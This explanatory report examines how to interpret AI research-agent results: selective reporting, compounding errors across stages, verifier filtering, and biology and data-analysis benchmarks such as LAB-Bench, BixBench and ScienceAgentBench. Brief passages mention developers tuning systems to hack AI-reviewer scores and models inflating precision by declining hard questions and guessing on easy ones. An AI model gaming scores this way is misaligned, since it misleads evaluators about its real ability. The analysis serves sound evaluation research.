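One success in one attempt is strong evidence that an agent is good. After 1,000 attempts, a good agent and a weak one would both almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so an announced success doesn't help distinguish them. The success still shows that the agent can do the task, which is sometimes what a reader wants to know.

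Disclosing the number of attempts helps a great deal, but a small sample still leaves the success rate very uncertain. If all 15 runs had the same chance of success, one success would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 32% for that chance. Benchmark results can also be vague about attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run, and for rarely stating how many runs they used.

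### Long chains of steps

Selection explains why demonstrations look good, but typical results look bad partly because research projects have many stages and a mistake at any one can ruin the whole project. If the stages are independent and all of them must succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of their success probabilities. For ten stages at 95% each, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An agent could therefore look nearly expert on a test of any one stage and still fail at about four projects in ten.

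An agent's chance of completing a project is the product of its success rates at each stage, and it rises steeply as those rates approach 100%. An agent that succeeds at 80% of stages completes 11% of ten-stage projects, and one that succeeds at 99% completes 90%. Steady progress on tests of single stages could therefore lead to a sudden rise in the share of whole projects that agents complete.

Kim and colleagues also removed two functions at once, which allows a rough check of the product rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing. If two missing functions were independent obstacles of equal difficulty, it would solve 0.365², or about 13%. It solved 9.6%, and the other three models also scored below the rates the rule predicts for them. One reason may be that the tasks with two missing functions required the agent to reproduce more experiments, an average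 of 8.7 instead of 6.1.

The rule is too pessimistic, however, about an agent that notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them. The stages are then no longer independent, because a failed test late in the project can lead the agent to repair an earlier step. Suppose a stage succeeds at first with probability s, and the agent repairs a share r of its failures. The stage's overall success rate becomes

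s + (1 − s)r.

With s = 95% and r = 80%, this is 99%, which raises the success rate for ten stages from 60% to 90%.

Debugging made a large difference in Kim and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o solved 35.3% of the tasks when it could choose its next action, but only 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. The first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. The agent recovered and produced working code in 29.1% of runs, but the code was also correct in only 18.6%. If the second group is part of the first, more than a third of the recovered programs ran without crashing but gave wrong results. Such errors are harder to notice than crashes because they produce no error message, so a plausible wrong number can carry through to every later stage.

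### What a filter is worth

Someone who runs an unreliable agent many times needs a way to pick out the successes. Suppose a share p of its outputs is good, and a verifier accepts good outputs at rate t and bad ones at rate f. Out of everything the agent produces, the verifier accepts a share pt that is good and a share (1 − p)f that is bad. The proportion of accepted outputs that are good is therefore

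pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives both rates for the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer. On ICLR 2025 submissions, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, it accepted 83% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 1,000 papers are good by the conference's standard. The reviewer will accept 83 of the good papers and 468 of the 900 bad ones. This removes almost half the papers but raises the share that are good only from 10% to 15%. Allowing for the stated margin of error in the 52% rate, the share after filtering is between about 13% and 18%.

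The developers consider the Automated Reviewer comparable with human reviewers. Both have a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of the rates at which a reviewer correctly accepts good papers and correctly rejects bad ones. But the Automated Reviewer accepts more bad papers, while human reviewers reject more good ones. In the NeurIPS experiment with duplicate committees, the second committee accepted only 48% of the papers that the first had accepted, and 17% of those that the first had rejected. When good papers are rare, wrongly accepting bad ones accounts for most errors, so the stricter human committee is the better filter. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers came from different conferences.

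A proof checker has an f close to zero. The last row of the next table is based on two assumptions. The checker accepts half of an agent's correct proofs, because the agent often fails to write them in the checker's language, and it accepts one in 10,000 bad results, because the formal statement occasionally doesn't match the original problem.

| Verifier | t | f | Share good if p = 50% | Share good if p = 10% | Share good if p = 1% |
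|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | 83% | 52% | 61% | 15% | 2% |
| Human committee | 48% | 17% | 74% | 24% | 3% |
| Proof checker (assumed rates) | 50% | 0.01% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% |

The proof checker misses more good outputs than the Automated Reviewer, but nearly everything it accepts is good, even when the agent fails 99 times in 100. Missed successes matter less if another run costs little. If 10% of the agent's papers are good (p = 10%), the Automated Reviewer's rate of accepting bad papers (f) would have to fall from 52% to about 1% for nine in ten accepted papers to be good.

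A 2021 experiment by Chen, Tworek and colleagues shows how much the choice of verifier matters. They gave Codex-S, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% with a single attempt at each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and automatic tests picked out a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure was only 44.5%. On about a third of the problems, a correct program was among the 100 but this method missed it. Four years later, Kim and colleagues similarly found that models checking their own work closed only part of the gap between one attempt and five.

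Rare successes are so useful in mathematics because a checker or a mathematician can confirm a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. OpenAI could therefore leave most of its 4,000 problems unsolved and still have a valuable collection of results. The same success rate is far less useful in a field where confirming a result takes a month of laboratory work. If 10% of an agent's claims are good, a laboratory that tests them at random will need an average of ten months to find each good one. A filter as weak as the Automated Reviewer would cut this to between six and seven months. Both figures assume that the laboratory test is always right.

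### DeepScientist's yield

DeepScientist, a system from Westlake University in China, is a useful case because its developers counted the failures. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (*DeepScientist*, 2025) gave it published methods for three AI research tasks and told it to improve on them. The tasks were to find which agent in a team caused a failure, speed up a language model's output, and detect AI-written text. The system proposed ideas, a language model scored them, and a coding agent tested the most promising. An idea succeeded if it beat the existing method.

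The system generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100 of them. Of these, 21 succeeded, or about one for every 240 ideas generated and one for every 52 tested. The search took about 20,000 hours of processor time, roughly 950 hours per success. The system improved on the best human method in all three tasks, by 183.7% on one measure of finding faults, 7.9% in detecting AI text and 1.9% in speed.

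The language model's scores seem to have helped filter the ideas. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task, the success rate was effectively zero. If those 300 ideas had succeeded at the selected ideas' rate of 1.9%, about six would have worked.

Many of the failures are not evidence against the ideas tested. Experts examined 300 failed tests and found that about 60% had ended early because of errors in the code. If that share holds for all the failures, only about 450 of the 1,100 ideas had a fair test, and 21 of those, or nearly 5%, succeeded. If the other ideas were equally good, flawless code would have raised the number of successes from 21 to about 50, and most ideas would still have failed.

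Selection can also exaggerate the size of an improvement. If someone tries several hundred equally good methods and keeps the highest score, luck will have raised that score by about three standard deviations on average. The 183.7% gain is probably too large to explain this way. A 1.9% gain in speed deserves more caution, because if measurements vary randomly by about 0.6%, the best of several hundred methods could appear 1.9% faster with no real advantage. Measuring the winner again on fresh data, without selecting again, would largely remove the exaggeration.

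The system also wrote five papers about its successes. An AI reviewer gave them an average rating of 5.9 and would have accepted three. Three human experts rated the same papers 5.0 on average, close to the 5.08 average for all submissions to ICLR 2025, most of which the conference rejected. The experts praised the ideas but rated soundness lower than the AI reviewer did. The risk of inflated scores grows if developers tune a system to raise its ratings from an AI reviewer, and *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* lists the hacking of review scores as a danger.

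Much as the filtering formula suggests, Weng and colleagues recommend large-scale trial and error where feedback is quick, but consider it impractical at present for expensive work such as synthesising drugs or training large models from scratch.

### Human scientists also select

Human scientists also abandon failed projects and publish the ones that work, so it may seem unfair to demand a full count of failures only from the developers of agents. Weng and colleagues make a similar point when they compare their low success rate to frontier research by people, where breakthroughs are also rare. They may well be right, although they give no count of human attempts. Such a count would be hard to make because scientists can reject ideas without writing them down. DeepScientist's 21 successes in 1,100 tests are therefore a fairer basis for comparison with human research than its 21 in 5,000 ideas.

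The objection shows that selection need not be dishonest and that a high failure rate does not prove an agent cannot do research. But a success by an agent is still less informative than a success by a person. A doctoral student can complete only a few substantial projects, so readers can roughly guess how many failures preceded a thesis. They cannot do the same for an agent, because its developer can run hundreds of projects in a short time.

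Attempts that take little time or money also strain the filters that human science already uses. Authors normally discard much of their weak work before submitting it, because writing a paper takes time and a bad one can damage their reputation. If half the submissions are good, 74% of the papers accepted by the committee in the table above are good. If agents submit so many weak papers that only 1% of submissions are good, that figure drops to 3%, even though the reviewers are just as accurate.

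Selective publication is a problem in human science for much the same reason. Readers see a positive study but cannot tell how many failed ones went unpublished. A fair comparison of people and agents would give both the same problems and count every attempt.

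## Written tests of laboratory biology: LAB-Bench and LABBench2

In July 2024, FutureHouse, which also built the drug-finding system Robin, tested people and language models on the same questions from LAB-Bench, a written test of the desk work around biology experiments. The tasks include finding a result in a paper and spotting a mistake in a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. People did far better than models at first, but models have since overtaken them on several parts. LABBench2 followed in 2026 with similar tasks in more realistic formats. In both tests, models only produce text, and nobody carries out an experiment.

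### Questions and scoring

In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) announced a test of 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. FutureHouse published about 80% of them and kept the rest private so that it could later check whether models had learned the public answers in training. The counts below are from Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, the documentation for a public version of the test.

| Category | What the model has to do | Public questions |
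|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Find and use a result in a research paper | 199 |
| SuppQA | Find information in a paper's supplementary files | 82 |
| FigQA | Interpret a figure | 181 |
| TableQA | Interpret a table | 244 |
| DbQA | Look up entries in biological databases | 520 |
| ProtocolQA | Work out what is wrong with a protocol | 108 |
| SeqQA | Read and manipulate DNA and protein sequences | 600 |
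| Cloning Scenarios | Answer multi-step questions about a cloning project | 33 |

DbQA and SeqQA make up 57% of the public questions, so an average over all questions would mostly reflect those two. The Cloning Scenarios are the hardest. In molecular cloning, a scientist inserts a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. Rodriques expected each scenario to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes.

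A model can decline a question by choosing the option "Insufficient information". Evaluators therefore calculate three numbers:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

precision = correct answers ÷ questions answered

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

Accuracy equals precision multiplied by coverage. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with four possible answers besides the option to decline. It answers 60, gets 45 right and declines the other 40. Its accuracy is 45%, its precision 75% and its coverage 60%. Guessing at random on those 40 questions would have added about ten correct answers, making its accuracy and precision both about 55%. Accuracy would rise by about ten points and precision would fall by about 20, with no change in the model's knowledge of biology. A scientist who acts on the answers would probably prefer the model that declines, because only a quarter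 of its answers are wrong.

Precision can also be misleading. Rodriques noticed that some models beat chance on the Cloning Scenarios without working out any of the answers. They declined the hard questions and guessed on the easier ones, where they could rule out unlikely options.

### People and models in 2024

At launch, people did much better than every model in every category, except that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on precision in TableQA.

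The comparison favored people, however, because they could use any tool except AI chatbots and the models had no tools. This difference matters most for LitQA2, SuppQA, DbQA and SeqQA, where many questions call for a search engine, a database or sequence software. A model that can't open a database will fail DbQA however well it reasons, and Rodriques predicted that tools would greatly improve scores in these categories. The results for figures, tables and protocols were better evidence of what the models couldn't do, because those questions need no tools. On FigQA, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance.

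The human baseline was also weak in one category, the Cloning Scenarios, which took so much work that people often did not think them worth answering. Rodriques warned that the human score there might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists, and Laurent and colleagues repeat this warning when they report that models have since passed it. The overall trend does not depend on that category. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looks at a wider group of multiple-choice biology tests, including LitQA2 and ProtocolQA, and finds that models now clearly exceed expert baselines on most of them.

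### How the format changes a score

LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks, none of them multiple choice. Most of its authors work at Edison Scientific, the company that built Kosmos. The benchmark adds questions about patents and clinical trials, and a category called SourceQuality, in which the model must explain why an expert panel excluded a particular study from a review of the medical evidence. Biology PhDs and PhD students wrote most of the literature questions, with instructions to make each one answerable from only one source.

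Laurent and colleagues compared the same models on the task types that both benchmarks cover. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and task type. Part of this drop comes from harder questions, but a change of format alone can also lower a score.

A multiple-choice question might show a bar chart of the heights of tomato plants that received different amounts of fertiliser and ask how tall the plants with the most fertiliser grew, with the options 4 cm, 48 cm, 61 cm and 9 m. A model that cannot read the chart can still rule out 4 cm and 9 m, which leaves it an even chance of guessing right. It would have almost no chance if it had to write the number itself.

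If a model can read a share k of such charts, and on the rest guesses among m plausible options, it will score

k + (1 − k)/m.

With k = 50% and m = 2, this is 75%. The same model, with the same ability to read charts, scores 50% on open questions, and 33% if it also has to find the paper containing the chart and manages this two times in three.

LABBench2 allows a real test of the last step, because its authors put each question about a figure or table in three formats. The model receives an image of the figure, or the whole paper, or only the question. These are the best scores on the leaderboard that Laurent and colleagues maintain, as it stood in August 2026:

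| What the model receives | Figures | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 66.3% | 95.0% |
| The whole paper | 64.4% | 88.0% |
| Only the question | 42.6% | 70.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has the top score for figures in all three formats, so that column is the cleaner comparison. Out of 101 questions, it answered 67 correctly when given the image, 65 when given the paper and 43 when it had to find the paper. Its score barely fell when it had to pick out the right figure in a long document, but fell by about a third when it also had to find the document.

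### LABBench2 scores in 2026

The best scores for the other subtasks show a similar division between finding text and extracting exact data.

| Subtask | Tasks | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialQA (clinical trials) | 120 | 93.3% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| PatentQA (patents) | 121 | 90.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| SourceQuality (reasons for excluding a study) | 150 | 90.0% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| LitQA3 (research papers) | 168 | 85.1% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
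| ProtocolQA2 (errors in protocols) | 125 | 61.6% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| DbQA2 (databases) | 86 | 45.3% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| SeqQA2 (sequences) | 400 | 44.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| SuppQA2 (supplementary files) | 125 | 36.8% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| CloningQA (complete cloning protocols) | 14 | 35.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

GPT-5.2 averages 34.5% without tools and 60.9% with web search and code execution, although the higher figure leaves out one of the 15 subtasks. The difference supports Rodriques's view that missing tools explained part of the gap in 2024.

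The cloning score is very uncertain. It equals five tasks out of 14, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 61%. A low score also partly reflects refusals. In June 2026, an outside re-run of GPT-5.2 came close to the scores that Laurent and colleagues had published, including four out of 14 on cloning. The model had declined about 40% of the cloning tasks on biosecurity grounds, so it solved roughly half of those it attempted.

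The leaderboard is also out of date, and its newest models are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Google published newer scores on 2 September 2026, in a table that Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) transcribes. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86.2% on LABBench2, Claude Opus 5 84.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 82.1%. Even a model that matched the leaderboard's best score on each of its 15 subtasks would average only 67%.

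Some of this jump is probably real progress, but it is hard to say how much. Google's table does not specify the models' tools or the question format, and format alone changed GPT-5.2's score on figures by more than 20 points. The models may also have used more computation on each question. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes the new model as taking extra reasoning steps and calling tools repeatedly on complex tasks.

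Laurent and colleagues report no human baseline for LABBench2, so a score of 86% doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than a working biologist. Rodriques expected this problem in 2024, when he wrote that a human baseline may stop being meaningful for tasks so laborious that people will not do them properly.

### BenchBench-Protocol

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from the records of scientists who use Benchling, a San Francisco company's software for planning and recording experiments. Laboratory problems that experts invent for a test may differ from those scientists usually meet. The benchmark's 149 tasks, based on 96 protocols, instead use the differences between a published protocol and the version a scientist adapted for a real experiment. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task.

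Changing one step of a protocol often requires changes to later steps. A scientist who replaces a green dye with a red one, for example, may also need a different microscope filter. The model receives a scientist's question and the published protocol, can search the internet, and writes a free-text answer. Another model grades the answer against a rubric that lists what a good response should cover. Each rubric item earns 0, 1 or 2 points, multiplied by a weight for its importance. If three items have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the answer earns 2, 1 and 0 points on them, it scores 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 out of a possible 12, or 67%.

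In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These are shares of the available points, which can be much higher than the share of problems solved. In *LifeSciBench*, a rubric-based test from OpenAI, Liu, Ho and colleagues report that their best model earned 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the 750 tasks, with the pass mark at 70% of a task's points.

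The choice of grader also affects the scores. GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers and was one of the nine models tested. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 of the tasks, every model's score rose. Claude's rose the most, from 55.0% to 65.6%, while the other eight gained about five points on average. Claude came first under both graders, so its lead seems reliable, but its absolute score could easily be several points higher or lower.

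Benchling has a commercial interest in these results. Singhal argues in the company's announcement, *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, that models need to learn from real experiments and their messy outcomes, and offers to help companies evaluate and improve AI. Benchling holds records of such experiments and says it serves more than 1,300 biotechnology companies. Buntz (2026), in *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time*, describes the company's wider bet on AI agents for scientific work. A benchmark on which models do moderately well but have plenty left to learn suits such a business. That is a reason to look closely at choices that lower the scores, though it does not make the scores wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they selected difficult tasks. Models may do better on the routine adjustments that fill most of a scientist's day.

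Singhal presents the benchmark as a test of whether models can troubleshoot and optimise protocols like expert scientists, but no scientists took it, and troubleshooting is the main purpose of only 29 of the 149 tasks. Nobody tried the models' suggestions in a laboratory. A rubric built from one scientist's solution may also give too little credit to a different change that would have worked as well, although expert review should catch some of these cases.

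### From a correct answer to a working experiment

Written tests provide good evidence about a model's knowledge and search ability, and both matter in a laboratory. A model that finds the right clinical trial nine times in ten can save a scientist a lot of reading. But troubleshooting is easier on paper than at the bench. In ProtocolQA2, an expert plants an error that is certain to spoil the experiment, and the model has to identify the one important mistake from a description of the bad result. A scientist at the bench first has to notice that something has gone wrong. The problem may then have several causes, or it may come from poor pipetting rather than the protocol.

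Much of what helps in that situation is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse at judging which approach an expert would consider most likely to work. Singhal gives examples of mistakes such as treating a sample as pure despite visible signs that it is not, and overlooking a small change in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Laurent and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks include evaluation in a physical laboratory. Only trials with people working in a laboratory can show whether a model's advice helps them.

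Most written questions also test one step at a time. Rodriques argued in 2024 that high accuracy on the Cloning Scenarios would probably be enough to make an AI system a useful assistant to molecular biologists. That may well be true if an expert checks its work, but the system may still be unable to plan a whole cloning experiment. In October 2026, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues tested this in *BenchBench-Cloning* with 50 tasks in which a model had to write a complete protocol for making a given plasmid. A simulator ran each protocol and passed it only if it ended with the right product and nothing else.

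GPT-6 Astra did best, producing a working protocol in 27% of its attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had scored 86.2% on LABBench2 a month earlier, did so in 4%. Astra solved 72% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

Many of the failed plans were nearly right. About two thirds of Astra's failures came from its primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. Models often designed two primers that each matched the correct sequence but would not work together in one reaction. The simulator may be stricter than a real reaction, where imperfect primers sometimes work.

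A missing control is harder to blame on the simulator. In one of 15 further tasks, models had to choose a set of DNA constructs that would show how cells read a gene past a stop signal. Of 39 submitted sets, 38 had four of the five necessary constructs right. None included the fifth, a control to rule out another explanation for the result. Sivakumar and colleagues warn that such flawed plans usually read as complete and well reasoned, and that the scientists most likely to rely on them have the least laboratory experience.

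## Data-analysis tests: BixBench and ScienceAgentBench

Once the data from a laboratory experiment are on a computer, an agent can do the rest of the work itself. ScienceAgentBench, from October 2024, and BixBench, from March 2025, test agents on this work. At launch, the best agents failed most of the tasks in both. The top score on a corrected part of BixBench has since reached 98%, so flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the early failures.

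### How BixBench turned analyses into questions

FutureHouse built BixBench to test AI agents on bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data such as gene sequences. Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) describe in *Announcing BixBench* how they collected 53 finished analyses from experts in the field. Each came with a hypothesis, the data, the analyst's code, a short summary of the result and a true-or-false verdict on the hypothesis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted several questions about each analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected every question. A language model then filtered out duplicates, leaving 296 questions.

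An agent receives the data and a question, then writes and runs an analysis with the usual bioinformatics software. A question might be how many genes are more active in treated cells than in untreated ones. According to Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference exactly, falls within a set range or is accepted by a language model acting as judge.

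When BixBench launched, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 9%. FutureHouse also tried a multiple-choice version. Both models did worse than random guessing when they could choose "insufficient information", because they chose it so often. Without that option, they scored slightly above chance, about the same as when they answered without running code on the data.

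The developers also ran each analysis ten times and took the most common answer. This didn't improve scores, and made them somewhat worse when the models could decline to answer. Voting helps only if the right answer is usually the most common one. Suppose an agent declines in half its runs, answers correctly in 30% and wrongly in 20%. A single run is right 30% of the time, but across ten runs, declining will usually be the most common response. Telling the agent not to draw plots raised scores a little, probably because the models had trouble reading their own figures.

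Rodriques and colleagues concluded that fully autonomous bioinformatics research was still out of reach, but they had not yet tested human experts on the same questions. If they had, they would probably have discovered sooner that many of the questions were faulty.

### A corrected BixBench

Phylo, which makes an agent for biologists called Biomni Lab, ran four agents on the full BixBench in February 2026. The best one got almost half of the questions wrong. This did not match what Phylo was hearing from its users, so its researchers examined the failures.

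Some were real mistakes, such as confusing genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active. In other cases the question was too vague. Some did not specify whether "benign" samples included "likely benign" ones, and others left open which of two standard methods to use. Sometimes the reference answer itself was wrong, so an agent that did the analysis properly could lose the mark. Analysts had run DESeq2, a program that expects raw counts, on already normalised data. They had also left out samples without saying why, or used a different file from the one in the question.

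To make BixBench-Verified-50, Phylo sampled questions from the full set and looked for faulty ones. With help from experts, it dropped some of these and reworded others or corrected their answers. It deliberately kept questions where a competent expert should be able to fill in a missing detail. It then reran the same four agents.

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
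| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% |

The agents were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the questions. A rough calculation shows how many of the original questions may have been impossible to answer. If a share b of them is impossible, and an agent scores g on the rest, its score on the full set is (1 − b)g. Therefore

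b = 1 − score on the full set ÷ score on the verified set.

This gives 41% for Biomni Lab and between 37% and 46% for all four agents. If the true figure is about 40%, a perfect agent would have scored only about 60% on the original BixBench.

At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly, and perhaps another 40% were impossible to answer. If so, flawed questions accounted for about half of its failures, and it would have scored about 28% on the sound questions alone. The agents of early 2025 were poor at this work, but not as poor as the published score made them look.

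The 40% is probably somewhat too high. Rewording a question to name the intended method makes it fairer, but can also make it easier, because it tells the agent which method to use. The 50 questions may also be easier than the other sound ones. Phylo has a commercial interest too, since its own agent came first on both sets. But all four agents improved by similar proportions, and Edison Analysis improved slightly more than Phylo's Biomni Lab, so there is little sign that Phylo made the questions favour its own product.

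Models also improved. The best evidence is on the full set, where Anthropic's models scored 17% in March 2025 and 39.5% in February 2026, although they ran in different scaffolds.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports BixBench scores of 80.5% for GPT-5.5 and 74.0% for GPT-5.4, without specifying the benchmark version. If the full set has a ceiling near 60%, neither score is possible on it. Both would fit the verified questions better, since GPT-5.2 had scored 61.3% on those about two months earlier. Unless OpenAI confirms which version it used, nobody can safely compare the 80.5% with the 17% score from 2025.

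The verified subset is now close to saturation. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* tests agents with "skills", ready-made instructions and code for common scientific tasks. GPT-5.4 answered 44 of the 50 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42, both without web access. GPT-5.5, which had more skills and could use the web, answered 49. The agents without web access mostly failed when they lacked a database or other resource the question required.

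GPT-5.5 missed one question in 50, which concerned how strongly cells depend on particular genes. In the dataset, a lower score means that cells depend on the gene more. The agent calculated its correlations correctly from the raw scores, but the reference answer requires reversing the scores' sign first. *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents* does not count this as a clear analytical failure, but Phylo had listed misreading the direction of such scores among the real gaps in agents' biological knowledge. Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them determines whether GPT-5.5 made any mistakes on the test.

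### Prescribing the method or grading the steps

Koch and colleagues prescribed the method in BixBench3 because an agent that chose a different valid method could lose marks for producing different output. They compared the agent's files with 138 files from the original studies and counted a file as correct if it preserved the main biological meaning.

Ambiguity therefore explains less of the best model's score of 0.48 than it did of the early BixBench scores. Dataset size was a major obstacle. Models averaged 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 GB of raw data and 0.10 on larger ones. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the lowest-scoring attempts often ended early or got stuck repeating a failed step. Formatting still affected the results. Claude Opus 5 laid out some files incorrectly in three of the 20 tasks, which lowered its overall score to 0.41.

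Phylo's alternative, BiomniBench, grades the steps of an analysis as well as its result. An agent can earn credit for choosing the right data, using a suitable statistical test and interpreting the results carefully, even if its final number differs from the reference. In early results from 15 tasks, senior pharmaceutical scientists scored 68.5, Biomni Lab 65.0 and junior scientists 48.5. The other three agents scored between 47.8 and 52.7. These scores provide the human comparison that BixBench lacked at launch, but they come from very few tasks and from the company that makes Biomni Lab.

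### ScienceAgentBench

The 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench cover bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Chen and colleagues give the agent an instruction and a description of the data. In some runs they add an expert's notes on terms, formulas and software. The agent must write a complete Python program that does the analysis and saves the result.

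The main measure is the success rate, the share of tasks on which the program's output meets a criterion specific to that task. A program that predicts whether drugs are toxic must reach a set level of accuracy on drugs outside its training data. A program that estimates from motion-sensor data when a person fell asleep and woke up must closely match the reference times. If the output is a figure, GPT-4o scores it against the original, and the score must be at least 60.

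A second measure, the valid execution rate, is the share of programs that run without errors and save their output under the right name. The researchers also record the cost and how closely each program resembles the reference program.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could run its programs and fix the errors, 92.2% of them ran properly but only 32.4% did what the task required. Nearly two thirds of the programs that ran gave a wrong or inadequate result. The expert notes raised the success rate to 34.3%, or two more tasks, but lowered the share of programs that ran properly to 86.3%. The notes sometimes recommended specialised software that the model could not use properly. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 42.2% without notes, at about 11 times the cost. Chen and colleagues reported it separately because it used extra computation for reasoning.

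Human evaluators also compared Claude's programs with the reference programs step by step. The failures often started early, and a quarter of the failed programs earned less than half the marks for loading the data.

### Later scores and a corrected version

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that runs agents on nine benchmarks under common conditions and records the cost. The project, based at Princeton University, added ScienceAgentBench in September 2025. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on it, 33.3%, and the newer GPT-5 scored 30.4%.

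Comparing o3's leaderboard score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 32.4% understates the improvement from a year of new models. The difference is just one task, but the leaderboard made a single attempt at each task, while Chen and colleagues counted the best of three. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, which averaged 14.7% on single attempts and reached 19.6% with the best of three. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited in the same proportion, it would have scored about 24% with one attempt, so o3's improvement would be about nine points.

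The scaffold affected scores even more than the model did. On the ScienceAgentBench leaderboard, o3 scored 33.3% with one scaffold and 9.8% with another. The lower-scoring run also cost more, at $31 for all the tasks compared with $12.

The team behind Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard has since paused adding models to concentrate on measuring reliability, according to an undated notice on the site. The newest model among the top three for ScienceAgentBench is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, with 30.4%. These scores are therefore poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, and they may not even show what the models of 2025 could do. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computations, the team found that a newer scaffold greatly improved Claude Opus 4.5's results. Grading by hand then raised its score from 77.8% to 95.5%.

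A corrected version of ScienceAgentBench appeared in April 2026. Moussa and colleagues used an automated tool to flag suspicious tasks, then checked those tasks by hand. They rewrote nine instructions and fixed the reference program or result for three other tasks. One instruction had specified the wrong statistic, and another had specified chemical structures instead of drug names.

These corrections had little effect. The best model that Moussa and colleagues trained went from 27.4% to 28.4%, a difference of one task. Only 12 of the 102 tasks (about 12%) needed correction, compared with perhaps 40% in BixBench. This is probably partly because Chen and colleagues prepared the original tasks carefully, revising 41 instructions after experts reviewed them.

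Weak models also gain little from repairs to a test, because they would fail most of the repaired tasks anyway. A model that solves 28% of sound tasks should gain at most three or four from 12 repairs, while a nearly perfect one could gain all 12. Faulty questions therefore distort scores more as models improve, and a test accurate enough for the agents of 2024 may be too inaccurate for those of 2026.

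For newer models, the closest comparison is with D3-Gym itself, a collection of 565 similar tasks that Moussa and colleagues built partly for training. On a sample of 75 tasks, 62 of GPT-5.4's programs ran and 29 passed, a success rate of 38.7%. But a language model had written the grading programs. In a separate check, they accepted only 66% of the solutions that human-written graders accepted, and 9% of those that human-written graders rejected. If the same error rates apply here, about 41 of GPT-5.4's programs were correct, since

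0.66 × 41 + 0.09 × 21 ≈ 29.

That would be a success rate of about 55%.

### BioMysteryBench

Even a carefully written question can have more than one defensible answer, because competent analysts may reach different conclusions from the same noisy data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. Experts wrote questions about real datasets, asking for facts about the samples that the original scientists had controlled or confirmed separately. An agent can use any method, and may have to work out which gene the scientists had switched off, or which of several people is the mother of another.

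The answer is known from the experiment, so the test can include problems that no human has solved from the data alone. Whoever wrote a question had to submit a notebook showing that the data contained the signal needed to answer it, which is much easier for someone who already knows the answer. Up to five experts then attempted each question, and 76 questions were solved by at least one expert. Anthropic reviewed the others, discarded four that were badly constructed and kept 23 as "human-difficult".

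Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% on the problems that humans could solve and 23.5% on the difficult ones. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 30% of the difficult problems. Anthropic concludes that Claude outperforms panels of experts on some tasks.

This is true of the individual problems, but it does not show that Claude is the better analyst overall. The difficult group contains only problems that every expert failed, so anyone with different strengths would look better there. The panels solved 77% of all 99 questions, while a single attempt by Opus 4.6 solved about 65% on average. That comparison is unfair to Claude because up to five people tried each question.

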